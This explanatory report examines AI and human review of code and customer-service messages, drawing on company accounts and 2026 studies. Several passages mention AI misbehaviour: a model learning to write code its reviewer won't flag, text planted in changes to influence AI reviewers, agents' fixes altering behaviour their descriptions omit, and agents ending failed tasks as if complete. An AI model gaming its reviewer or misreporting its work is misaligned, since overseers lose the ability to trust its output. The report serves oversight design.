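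Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different bugs. If each of five reviewers has a 40% chance of missing a bug, and their misses are independent, all five will miss it only about 1% of the time. But if they all have the same blind spots, that figure stays at 40%, the same as for a single reviewer.

Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Codex's writer and reviewer are the same underlying model, but argue that finding a fault takes less work than writing correct code. The writer may have to search through many possible solutions, while the reviewer needs to find only one case where the finished code fails. This argument is good when the writer has made a slip, such as forgetting the double press, but weaker when the model has misunderstood the task, because a reviewer with the same misunderstanding will try the wrong cases.

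OpenAI also monitors whether the reviewer still finds useful problems in Codex's code, but admits that it has no clean way to measure the risk directly. Trębacz warns that a model might also learn to write code in a way that its reviewer doesn't flag. This could happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards code for passing review can reward code that only looks right to the reviewer.

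Some outside evidence comes from paddo, who has Claude review each change and then asks a model from another company to review it again. In 29 of 51 cases between 20 September and 27 October 2026, the second model found a serious bug in a change that Claude had already reviewed. In one case, the code counted a refund twice after the payment service timed out, and two models from different companies found the bug separately.

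The figures are rough, as paddo says. One pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 cases, some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews, and Claude judged which findings were real. The figures also lack a comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. However, when paddo ran one coding task repeatedly, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. The task involved writing code rather than reviewing it, but the results suggest that a model can make the same error again when it repeats a task.

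A second AI reviewer from another company is therefore a reasonable addition for risky changes. A person or another tool has to check its findings, because about a quarter of the findings in paddo's logs were wrong. Risky changes also still need review by a person who knows the product, since no model from any company passed one of paddo's tasks.

### Cloudflare's specialist reviewers

When an engineer at Cloudflare opens a merge request, up to seven AI reviewers divide the review by subject, covering security, performance, code quality, documentation, release management and the company's own engineering rules. Each can open other files and search the code. Another AI agent, the coordinator, then removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are, and posts a single comment. It can approve a change that looks clean or block one with a serious fault.

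The system uses fewer of its seven reviewers for small, low-risk changes, according to daily.dev's *Orchestrating AI code review at scale*. A change can contain text meant to influence the AI that reviews it, so the system cleans the text it passes to the reviewers.

sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), a summary of Cloudflare's account, gives the results for the first 30 days. The system carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests, or about 2.7 reviews each, because it looks again after the author makes corrections. Half of the reviews took less than 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Before this, engineers in Cloudflare's internal projects often waited hours for a colleague's first review.

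Cloudflare's average review cost $1.19, and the month's total was about $156,000, according to ZenML's *AI-Orchestrated Code Review System at Scale*. Anthropic's Code Review, which also uses a team of agents, generally cost $15 to $25 per review when the company introduced it in March 2026. At those prices, Cloudflare's reviews that month would have cost between $2 million and $3.3 million. Neither company has published figures showing whether the more expensive review finds more bugs.

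Cloudflare's system made 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. The company deliberately keeps the number per review low, for much the same reason that OpenAI favours precision. Engineers used the emergency override on only 0.6% of merge requests, or roughly 290. This suggests that the system seldom blocks people in a way they find intolerable, but it does not measure how often the system is wrong. Engineers may find it quicker to change the code than to override a mistaken finding, and they have no reason to use the override when a review misses a bug.

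### A study of 3,109 pull requests

Chowdhury and Ferdous studied AI reviewers independently of the companies that build them. They used a public collection of agent-authored pull requests on GitHub and selected 3,109 that had review comments. They compared outcomes among the 2,456 that had comments but no formal verdict, such as an approval or a request for changes.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
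|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.20% | 34.88% | 19.93% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.37% | 21.60% | 10.03% |

The study concludes that AI reviewers cannot effectively replace human ones. The difference in merge rates is far too large to be chance, but a merge rate doesn't measure the quality of a review, since a reviewer that finds a fatal flaw lowers the rate. The AI reviewers also didn't decide what to merge. The study classifies changes by who left comments, so a change counts as reviewed only by AI even if a maintainer read it and merged or closed it without commenting.

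The gap may also reflect which changes people choose to comment on. AI reviewers can comment automatically on everything, while maintainers tend to focus on changes they might want. Suppose maintainers receive 100 pull requests for work they want and 100 for work they don't, and merge 70% of the wanted ones and 20% of the others, regardless of comments. If they comment on 90 of the wanted changes and 10 of the unwanted ones, they will merge 65% of the changes with human comments and 25% of the rest, a 40-point gap that the comments did nothing to cause.

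Some of the study's figures fit this explanation. The share of pull requests still open was twice as high when only AI had commented, as expected if nobody at the project was paying attention. When both people and AI reviewers commented, projects merged between 61% and 68%, much closer to the rate for people alone. But inattention that leaves requests open explains only a small part of the gap. Excluding open requests, the merge rates are 56% for AI alone and 76% for people alone, still a gap of about 20 points. The study can't show how much of that gap comes from the reviews, and the paper acknowledges that correlation does not imply causation.

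The study also found that, of the 98 pull requests that had only AI comments and closed without merging, 60.2% had comments that were mostly noise, meaning that no more than 30% of them raised a significant problem. The study identified significant comments partly by searching for keywords, such as terms for crashes and security flaws, and then classified them by hand. The search might have missed a comment such as "this pays the customer twice". The study did not score comments on the 127 merged requests, so it doesn't show whether those were less noisy. The account with the most closed requests, 36 of the 98, belongs to GitHub's security scanning service, which does a narrower job than a general AI reviewer. The study supports complaints that automated comments are often unhelpful, but it is weak evidence that they cause projects to abandon changes.

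### Reviewers with the power to block or approve

Companies have given AI reviewers more authority during 2026. Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers' code* (2026) says that every OpenAI engineer's pull request now goes through an AI security review that can block the merge without human involvement. This evidence is secondhand, because the article summarizes a report by the technology site The New Stack. The power to block seems to be newer than OpenAI's article of December 2025, which describes a reviewer that comments. The Four Signals summary also says that OpenAI's review models scored as "superhuman" on benchmarks for correctness and security, but it doesn't identify the benchmarks or the humans the models were compared with. A security review that can only block merges adds a check without removing one, so even if it misses a flaw, the code is no less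 safe than it would be without the review.

Anthropic has gone further and lets its reviewer approve pull requests. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* presented the product as help for developers who had time only to skim. The company's Reddit account, u/ClaudeOfficial, wrote that the tool would not approve pull requests because that was "still a human call." According to the Reddit post, the share of pull requests within Anthropic that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, because an engineer can ignore a mistaken finding without marking it. The post gives no estimate of the bugs that the tool missed.

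Eight months later, on 23 November, Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, which combines Code Review with two newer agents. PR Steward fixes failed tests, resolves conflicts with other changes and responds to reviewers' comments, but cannot approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals follows the team's written policy and can base its decision on Code Review's findings. According to Help Net Security, a developer can start the process with one command once a change is ready. If Claude also wrote the change, the same family of models may have handled every step from writing to approval, and a misunderstanding at the start could go unnoticed throughout.

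ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company's warning that the tool "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues." Anthropic advises teams to begin in observe-only mode, which lets them measure how often that happens in their own code. While people still review everything, a team can count the changes that Claude would have approved but in which a colleague or a later incident revealed a serious fault. That count measures Claude's misses better than the number of comments or merges does.

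## How well do human approvers work as AI output grows?

Suppose the online shop's engineers open 40 pull requests a week and their colleagues have 25 hours to review them, or 37.5 minutes per request. If AI agents multiply the number of requests by 2.09, as happened at one company, the same 25 hours allow only 18 minutes per request.

Reviewers who spend 37.5 minutes on each request would finish 40 of the 84 that now arrive each week. After four weeks, about 175 requests would be waiting, and a new one would wait more than a month. To avoid the queue, reviewers have to read twice as fast or leave some requests unread. The shop could instead raise reviewing time to 52 hours a week, but that cost appears in the budget. Less thorough reviews are almost invisible, because the record looks the same whether a colleague studied the change for half an hour or approved it in a minute.

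### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company that faced this choice. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The unnamed company gave the researchers records covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

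The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold rise. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
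| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of requests that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, but there were 3.1 times as many requests, so people still reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before. The number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of the new one.

Most of the reviewers' extra work was approving requests without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three requests a month throughout, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. A silent approval is not necessarily a rubber stamp, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to add to a good change, and half of all requests were already approved silently before the surge. But the changes also got longer, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. In the shop's case, a reviewer who once had 64 seconds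 for each line would now have 18.

Reviewers seem to have cut back on reviewing all code, whoever wrote it, rather than trusting the AI's code too much. He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-labelled requests also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. Some of the decline in human review was deliberate, because late in the period the company began to send requests through AI review and automatic approval.

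### What a flat revert rate can hide

The company's revert rate did not rise, and its merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. They interpret these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is reasonable, but a revert rate is only a rough measure of how well reviewers work.

Suppose the shop merges 1,000 changes a month, and reviewers see another 20 with serious faults. Careful reviewers stop 12 of the 20, so 8 get through. Engineers later revert half of those 8, plus 16 sound changes for other reasons, such as customers disliking a new feature. That makes 20 reverts, or about 2% of merged changes. If hurried reviewers stop only 6 of the 20, 14 get through and reverts rise to 23. Customers meet 75% more serious faults, but the revert rate rises by only about 0.3 percentage points. A monthly count of 20 varies by four or five through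 chance alone, so nobody would notice the increase.

Repairs that don't count as reverts may also have increased. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer at the company grew 2.6 times by April 2026, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. AI may have made old bugs easier to fix, or the new code may have needed more repairs. He and colleagues found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, the same developer was no more likely to fix a bug in that repository than to add a feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the check misses repairs by other developers and faults that take longer to surface.

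They also found that requests with the AI label were less likely to be reverts, but this doesn't show that AI-written code is reverted less often. If people usually write the reverts themselves, few AI-written requests will be reverts, however faulty the AI's code is.

The flat revert rate could mean that the earlier human reviews had prevented few reverts, that AI reviewers caught problems in code people no longer read, or that faults were building up unnoticed. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

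### Who reviews the agents' work on GitHub

Public projects offer a much larger sample, but their records include only what people chose to write down. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in popular GitHub projects.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
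| AI only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| People and AI | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

Of the 12,975 requests with some review, AI systems alone handled 59%, people and AI together 31%, and people alone 10%. (The paper's text gives 40.34% for the mixed group, which would bring the total to 109%. The shares here come from its counts.)

Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, report that projects merged 71.5% of what appear to be the same 33,596 requests. Even if the projects had merged every request that a person visibly reviewed, more than three quarters of the merged requests would have no human review on record. Duma and colleagues warn that a maintainer may read a change and merge it without commenting, which their method counts as no review. The share that nobody read is therefore lower, by an unknown amount, but an auditor would find it hard to tell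 which of the changes without a recorded review someone had read.

The gap also appears in human-written pull requests. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the human ones. But about 26% of human comments on the agents' requests were instructions to an AI system, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-authored requests. The remaining comments include remarks as slight as "thanks", so not all of them assess the code.

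Counting comments can therefore mislead. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it covers drew more comments on average than human ones, and interprets this as greater reviewer engagement. But AI systems wrote 72% of the review comments on agent-authored pull requests in Duma and colleagues' sample. A higher count shows closer human attention only if it excludes comments written by AI.

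Studies also disagree about whether human review is becoming more or less common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of merged agent-authored requests had no human review in mid-2025, but that this share fell by early 2026 towards the steady rate of about 14% for human-authored requests. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review became rarer over the same months. Open-source maintainers may have grown warier of agents while a firm with an output target relaxed its checks, but neither study tests that explanation.

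Whether agents' work gets more independent review than people's also depends on who counts as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agent-authored requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' work gets more independent review if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Separation of duties treats the developer as the author, so a company measuring its review rate should exclude these approvals.

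An average review rate can hide a few people who skip review much more often than the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written requests was typically about 8 points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors produced it. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. But that group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI-written requests. Some of these people were already merging code without review, and using agents increased the amount they merged.

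### Does an approval mean that someone checked?

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,059 pull requests written by coding agents with 953 written by people in five busy open-source projects between January and June 2025. Nearly all of the agents' requests came from Devin.

| | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Review or comment from another account | 89% | 95% |
| Approval from another account | 35% | 53% |
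| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

In a separate set of performance fixes (changes meant to make software faster), the approval rates were 24% for agents and 41% for people. Approvers were more reluctant to accept agents' work, but the work they did approve fared as well as people's. The table also shows that these projects apply approval loosely to people. They merged 61% of the human requests that nobody else had approved, and in 88% of those cases the author did the merging.

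Lower approval could mean that the agents' code was worse or that fewer people reviewed it properly. One pair of requests in the crewAI project suggests that fewer people reviewed it properly. Devin proposed deleting two lines of code, received an automated comment posted from a maintainer's account, and closed the request after eight days without approval. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the request within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. The quality of the code cannot explain the difference. The 89% in the table also overstates how much people reviewed, because a similar automated comment was the only outside response to 162 of the project's 283 agent-authored requests.

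Qi and colleagues then measured the software's speed before and after 30 of the agents' merged performance fixes. Eighteen fixes achieved the speedup the agent had claimed, three achieved a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved in ways that their descriptions did not mention. One altered a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, so that it let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active.

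The researchers chose fixes that changed a test and were feasible to run, so the failure rate may not hold for agents' fixes in general. They also didn't run human-written fixes for comparison, and not every merged fix had an independent reviewer who could have caught the problem. The result still shows that an organisation can't treat a merge as proof that somebody verified the claim. Of the 28 merged fixes whose tests also ran on the old code, 17 had tests that passed on that code unchanged, so those tests could not have shown an improvement. A reviewer of a speed improvement could ask for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

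### Tired reviewers and trusted machines

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers who review code, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The study covers a single large software company, and three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

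Among surveyed developers who could compare reviewing before and after AI began writing code, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%. A majority also reported less patience and focus. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs". About 9% of the developers invited took part, and those fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to respond. The survey also measured what developers believe about their reviews, not how many faults they missed.

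AI reviewers have not clearly eased the pressure on human reviewers. Most respondents use AI to help them review, and 78% of those asked said it had improved the quality of their reviews, while 68% said it had made them faster. Yet respondents who used it had no less difficulty keeping up, and by one measure slightly more, probably because developers with too much to review are the ones who turn to AI for help. AI review may still help, but managers can't count on it to clear the queue. Reading its output also takes time, and 53% of respondents found the AI's comments too wordy or complex at least half the time.

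Help from a machine also brings the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's judgement instead of checking for oneself. A reviewer may overlook the double refund because the AI reviewer didn't flag it, or may follow a wrong suggestion because it came from a system that is usually right. Rubber-stamping doesn't require trust in the machine, since a reviewer with 30 requests waiting may approve one that he suspects nobody has checked. When time is short, each problem makes the other worse. According to older automation research cited by He and colleagues, people come to rely too much on machines when they can't keep up with what they supervise.

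Newman and colleagues' respondents describe both kinds of mistake. About 46% worried at least half the time that their review was insufficient after relying on AI. One interviewee said that some AI comments look plausible but make no sense, and that code authors act on them and introduce new problems. Respondents had found helpful ways to deal with most faults of AI review tools, but the researchers report none for overreliance.

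Agarwal and colleagues mention a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' requests over time and commented less. The reviewers may have become complacent, or they may have responded sensibly to agents that were improving. Telling the two apart requires changes with known faults, which a company can plant in its own review queue.

Approvers of customer messages face a similar problem, with even less time for each draft. The studies above all concern code, so their percentages do not apply to customer support, but the same arithmetic does. A worker who approves 60 drafts an hour, of which one in 200 is wrong, sees an error about once every three hours and twenty minutes, and each good draft in between gives her a reason to approve the next one a little faster.

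A more accurate AI system can make a human approver's job harder, because rare errors are easier to miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 10,000 draft replies to customers are wrong and the approver catches 80% of them, so 10 bad replies go out. A new model makes only 10 errors in 10,000 drafts, but they are now so rare that she catches only 20%, and 8 bad replies go out. The model makes 80% fewer errors, but customers receive only 20% fewer bad replies. The company still pays her to read every draft, though she now stops only 2 errors in 10,000, down from 40.

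### Which remedies help?

Newman and colleagues asked survey respondents which measures they had used or seen used, and which two of those had helped most. Few respondents could pick a measure that few had tried, so the last column divides the third column by the second.

| Measure | Used or seen | In top two | Top-two share among those who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
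| Authors explain the purpose and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| A block on very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Training or sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% | 83% |
| Meetings or messages about review norms | 22% | 3% | 14% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because someone who has seen just two measures may put both in the top two by default. All the columns record opinions, and Newman and colleagues stress that reported helpfulness does not prove effectiveness.

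Smaller changes address a common complaint, as about 47% of respondents said the changes they review are too large at least half the time. Nachuma and Zibran found that larger agent-written requests were less likely to be merged, even after controlling for which agent wrote them and whether anyone reviewed them. This fits the idea that size puts reviewers off, but it doesn't show that they find more faults in small changes. Splitting a 240-line change into four also leaves reviewers with the same 240 lines to read and, as noted earlier, risks nobody considering the overall design. A size limit is most useful if it makes the author remove unrequested changes.

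Reviewers have less work when authors are responsible for checking their own changes first. About half of Newman and colleagues' respondents said that authors are now more often unable to explain their own changes, compared with 26% who said this happens less. One interviewee said he had ended up coaching an author's AI system through the comments. If the shop's engineer reads the refund function before asking for a review, she can notice in two minutes that the agent misunderstood her, whereas a reviewer would first have to work out what she wanted.

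Other reviewers set similar conditions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that most did not reject AI-written changes on principle. They wanted a limited scope, a reason tied to the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, an author who answers questions, and someone to maintain the code after it is merged. A form asking for these things isn't enough, because an agent can fill it in. A short conversation is harder to fake, and a reviewer who gets no sensible answer can return the change without reading it.

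Author responsibility works best when the author knows the code, but AI makes it easier to change code without knowing it. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), about two thirds of the requests that people wrote with AI came from contributors with no ownership of the code they were changing. Projects approved requests from low-ownership contributors faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. Unless those changes were easier, reviewers gave the least scrutiny to changes whose authors were least able to check their own work. The code-owner rules described earlier would send such changes to someone who knows the files.

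Protected review time is the most direct way to handle the workload calculated at the start, but only 35% of respondents who had seen extra people or hours put it in their top two. Setting aside time for review does little good if promotions depend on something else. One interviewee mentioned a target of three merged requests a week, and every hour spent reviewing a colleague's code takes time away from meeting such a target. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the amount and depth of code review as well as for output. Finding enough review time also gets harder as volume grows. The shop can probably find 52 hours a week for twice the volume, but an eightfold rise like Anthropic's would take 200 hours, or five full-time reviewers.

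Beyond that point the shop has to require fewer approvals and have reviewers check each request more thoroughly. If it lets software approve the 54 safest of its 84 weekly requests, reviewers can use their 25 hours to spend 50 minutes on each of the other 30, which is more than they had before the shop began using agents. The gain depends on how well the shop sorts the requests by risk.

The shop also has to make sure that reviewers use the 50 minutes. It could require them to write a sentence or two with each approval, naming the worst thing the change could do and explaining how they ruled it out. For the refund function, the answer might be "A double press could pay the refund twice. I tried it, and it paid once." This takes an honest reviewer a minute, gives an auditor something to read, and makes an empty approval easier to spot. Reviewers may still paste in a stock phrase or let an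 AI system write the answer, so a team leader needs to check some of the answers against the code.

Fewer approvals also mean fewer chances to learn. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 62% of respondents said reviewing feels less like mentoring than it used to, and one interviewee called reviewing his main way of understanding what was happening in the product. If a shop's engineers stop reading routine changes, in two years there may be nobody who knows the payment code well enough to review the risky ones. The shop can slow this loss by having junior engineers read some of the 54 safe requests each week, with a senior colleague to answer their questions, even though these requests don't need their approval.

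## How are messages to customers checked before they are sent?

Someone who approves 60 drafts an hour may soon stop reading them closely, so a company has good reason to ask which replies need approval. It can keep having a person approve every reply, let the AI system send most replies and hold the risky ones for a person, or let the AI system send everything and have a supervisor read a sample afterwards.

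### Drafts, holds and samples

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the online shop's AI writes 10,000 replies a week, of which 200 are wrong. Half of the errors are about refunds or legal rights and cost the shop £400 each. The other half are about simpler matters and cost £40 each. Reviewing a reply costs £1.50 in a worker's time, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. If the shop holds only risky replies for review, it holds the 1,000 about refunds or legal rights.

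| Arrangement | Cost of review | Wrong replies customers receive | Cost of those replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft mode | £15,000 | 40 | £8,800 | £23,800 |
| Automatic sending, risky replies held | £1,500 | 120 | £12,000 | £13,500 |
| Automatic sending, 200 replies sampled later | £300 | 200 | £44,000 | £44,300 |

Draft mode lets the fewest errors through, but the shop spends £13,500 on reading 9,000 simple replies to prevent £3,200 of harm, and every customer has to wait. Holding is cheapest here because the shop can tell which replies are risky. If its sorting software missed half of the costly errors, holding would cost £29,500, more than draft mode. Sampling can reveal sorting mistakes, so a shop that holds some replies should also sample the rest.

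Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, tested both draft mode and automatic sending in 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 5,940 service workers with less than a year in the job. About half, chosen at random, got an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. They could send the draft with one click, edit it or ignore it.

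Access to the assistant shortened chats by 1.1%, or 5.7 seconds, and raised the average customer rating by 0.042 on a five-point scale. It had no clear effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days. The time saving was small partly because workers used the drafts in only 21.5% of chats. Workers also spend part of a chat getting approval for a solution from the seller or another system, which a faster draft does not speed up. A shop that expects draft mode to multiply its output should first measure how much of their time workers spend writing.

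Workers who used a draft sent it unchanged about three times as often as they edited it, and this became more common during the four weeks. The drafts may have been good, or workers may have begun to approve them without checking them carefully. The steady rate of repeat contacts suggests that bad replies did not increase sharply, but it would not reveal overpayments, since a customer who gets too much money has no reason to complain.

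In August 2024, Taobao let an AI agent answer some customers directly while a worker supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 302 workers who had the agent with 345 who did not. Chats on the standard issues the agent could handle became 16.8% shorter, but ratings for those chats fell by 0.412 points. Repeat contacts within seven days did not clearly change. Workers with the agent got slightly better ratings on their other chats, apparently because they could give those customers more attention.

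In 65% of the chats that the agent began, a person took over, so automatic sending still needed a lot of human work. Current models may need less help. Customers rated the chats that the agent finished alone 0.858 points lower than similar chats handled by people, but they didn't come back more often. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to how the agent communicated, not to whether it solved the problem. A shop therefore can't use ratings alone to find wrong answers.

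### One refund request, check by check

The islander who paid £18 for delivery now asks for her money back. Under a policy that took effect last Monday, the shop refunds £9 to customers in her position.

The AI should first check the customer's identity. A login is good evidence, but an email address is weak evidence because people can forge it. If she has only sent an email, the AI can explain the general policy, but it should ask her to log in before it discusses her order or pays anything.

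The shop checks the customer's message for signs of distress or complaint before the AI drafts a reply. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an AI agent that questions distressed customers and routes them to the right help. Its handoffs to human staff had a precision and recall above 90%, so it missed fewer than one in ten of the customers who needed a person. But the automated evaluation agreed with human raters only about 60% of the time on subjective qualities such as empathy and frustration, compared with 76–92% on objective criteria. A company therefore can't assume software will recognise frustration as reliably as it recognises a request for a refund.

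At Taobao, the software that looked for frustration tended to react late in the chat, after much of the damage had occurred. The shop can avoid some of this delay by using facts as well as tone. If the customer has written about the same fee twice before, her third message should go to a person even if it is polite. A Harvard article reports that AI-suggested replies helped workers answer repeat complaints quickly but barely improved customers' mood. Many of these complaints came from recurring delivery problems that a better message could not fix.

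If the message passes, the AI drafts a reply and the grounding check compares each claim with the shop's records. For example, the order supports "you paid £18", and the current policy supports "you can have £9 back". The check should fetch the policy separately instead of reusing the AI's copy. Suppose the AI found last month's version, which allowed only £5. A check against that copy would approve a £5 refund, and the customer would lose £4. Each policy needs a start date, an end date and a rule about which orders it covers, so that the check can find the right version.

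Many grounding checks use a language model, so their results can vary. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on checking contracts against company policies, found that repeated runs on the same contract could give different decisions, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. This happened mostly with ambiguous policies. If repeated checks of the same message give different results on one rule, the shop should probably rewrite that rule.

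The next step is to search the message for promises and statements about rights. "We will refund £9" commits the shop to a payment, and "you can no longer return this" could wrongly persuade a customer to give up a legal right. The shop can have a lawyer approve a set of paragraphs about rights and hold any reply that departs from them. The software can check a promised payment by comparing the sum in the reply with the sum in the payment system.

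The AI's own report that it has made a refund is not enough evidence to tell the customer so. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated office and customer-service tasks and examined 79,853 failed attempts. In 67% of them, the agent had changed a record, met no explicit error in its last step and ended the conversation normally. A supervisor who read only the final message could easily have thought the task was complete. It is safer to let the payment system insert "we have refunded £9" after the payment goes through.

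The last check on the text looks for personal data that the customer doesn't need or shouldn't have. Limiting the AI to the customer's own orders prevents most disclosures, but those orders may contain other people's details. For example, the courier's notes might name a neighbour who took in a parcel and mention that he is usually at home during the day. Software can find card numbers and addresses by their format, but it can't find a remark about a neighbour's habits that way, so the shop should keep the courier's notes away from the AI unless it needs them.

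### Limits in the payment system

Some companies already let AI make refund decisions. *When AI Decides* (Fang, Yuan and Zhang) describes an experiment on a large e-commerce platform with nearly one million customers. AI offered some of them a partial refund without requiring them to return the goods. At that scale, even a rare error could be expensive.

The shop's AI refunds the islander by sending the payment system a request, known as a tool call, with an order number and a sum. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a guard, a program that checks each tool call against the company's policy before the call takes effect. The guard has to check the details of each call because an agent with permission to use the refund tool could still use it to pay a sum the policy forbids.

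The shop could instead write "never refund more than £10" in the AI's prompt, the text that instructs the model. This makes a large refund less likely, but the model processes the instruction along with the rest of the conversation, including the customer's arguments. The payment system only compares the refund amount with the limit, so it rejects a £50 refund no matter how the customer phrased the request or how the AI interpreted it.

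Agents can retrieve a rule and still break it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of giving agents the same policy, which told them to offer a credit before paying a refund. No software enforced the order. The agents retrieved the policy in all 30 trials of each version. They avoided paying a refund too early in all 30 trials of one version, 29 of another and 26 of the third.

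As in Intercom's pilot, a perfect record in so few trials is weak evidence that the agent reliably follows the rule. An agent that broke the rule 9% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all 30 trials. With 1,000 refund requests a week, that agent would pay about 90 customers too early each week.

If the shop caps each payment at £10 but not the total, the AI could still refund £9 six times on one order. The shop therefore needs caps per order, per customer and per day, and the AI's account must not have permission to change them.

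Other rules depend on what the customer has said. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a different paper from the one of the same name on contracts, points out that a guard without access to the conversation cannot check such conditions, such as whether the customer declined a credit. A guard that searches for the word "decline" will miss "just give me my money". The paper's system uses a second AI to read the conversation before each action that changes a record. This helps with rules about what people said, but the second AI can misread the conversation. Rules about sums should stay in ordinary code.

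### When to send without review

Whether to hold a reply that passes these checks depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much an error would cost. The shop should send it automatically when:

P(error) × cost of error < cost of review + cost of delay

Suppose P(error), the probability that the reply is wrong, is 2%, a review costs £1.50, and a short delay costs nothing. If an error would cost £40, the expected loss is 2% × £40 = £0.80, which is less than the cost of a review, so the shop should send the reply. If an error would cost £400, the expected loss is £8, so the shop should hold the reply for review. At this error rate, a review is worthwhile when an error would cost more than £75.

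Delay can make a review cost more than it saves. A customer in a live chat who has to wait ten minutes may leave, and if that costs the shop £7 on average, the total cost of a review rises to £8.50. Sending the reply without review is then cheaper, even when an error would cost £400. The reply may still contain an error, so the shop might do better to add reviewers during busy hours.

The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 60%, the shop should multiply the expected loss by 0.6 before comparing it with the cost of review. If 2% of messages contain a £100 error, the value of reviewing each message falls from £2 to £1.20, which is less than the review costs. Rubber-stamping thus weakens the economic case for review. The calculation doesn't apply where the law requires a person to approve a message.

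The cost of an error is harder to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, based its figure on the future business a company loses when an undetected error drives a customer away. The shop should add the refund, the time spent apologising and any legal costs. It should also allow for rare but very expensive errors, such as a reply that invents a company policy. If one wrong reply in 1,000 leads to public embarrassment that costs £100,000, that adds £100 to the average cost of an error.

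The shop can estimate the error rate by having people carefully check a trial batch of replies. If they find ten errors in 500 replies, the best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3.7%. If an error costs £40, even a 3.7% rate gives an expected loss of £1.48 per reply, just below the cost of a review. The shop should do this separately for each subject, because the error rate could be 2% overall but 0.5% for delivery dates and 10% for refunds.

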